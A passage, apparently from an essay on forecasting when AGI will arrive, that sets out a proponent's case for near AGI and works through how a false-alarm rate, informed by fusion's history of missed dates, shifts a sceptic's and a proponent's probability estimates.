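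A careful proponent of near AGI can argue without insiders' testimony, relying instead on what AI systems have done, the billions of dollars customers pay for them, and how quickly developers can test new ideas. Forecasters with no stake in an AI company have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The proponent can add that a method based on elapsed time would have failed to predict almost everything AI has achieved since 2020. Someone persuaded by this might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years before considering any company's opinion.

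In the earlier calculation, a false-alarm rate of 60% raises the sceptic's 8% to 12% and the proponent's 50% to 60%. A rate of 20% raises the same starting figures to 28% and 82%. Fusion's record of missed dates matters through its effect on this rate, and changing the rate from 60% to 20% moves either person's forecast by about 16 to 22 percentage points. The two forecasts are about 50 points apart at both rates because the sceptic and the proponent disagree about how strongly today's AI performance points to AGI.
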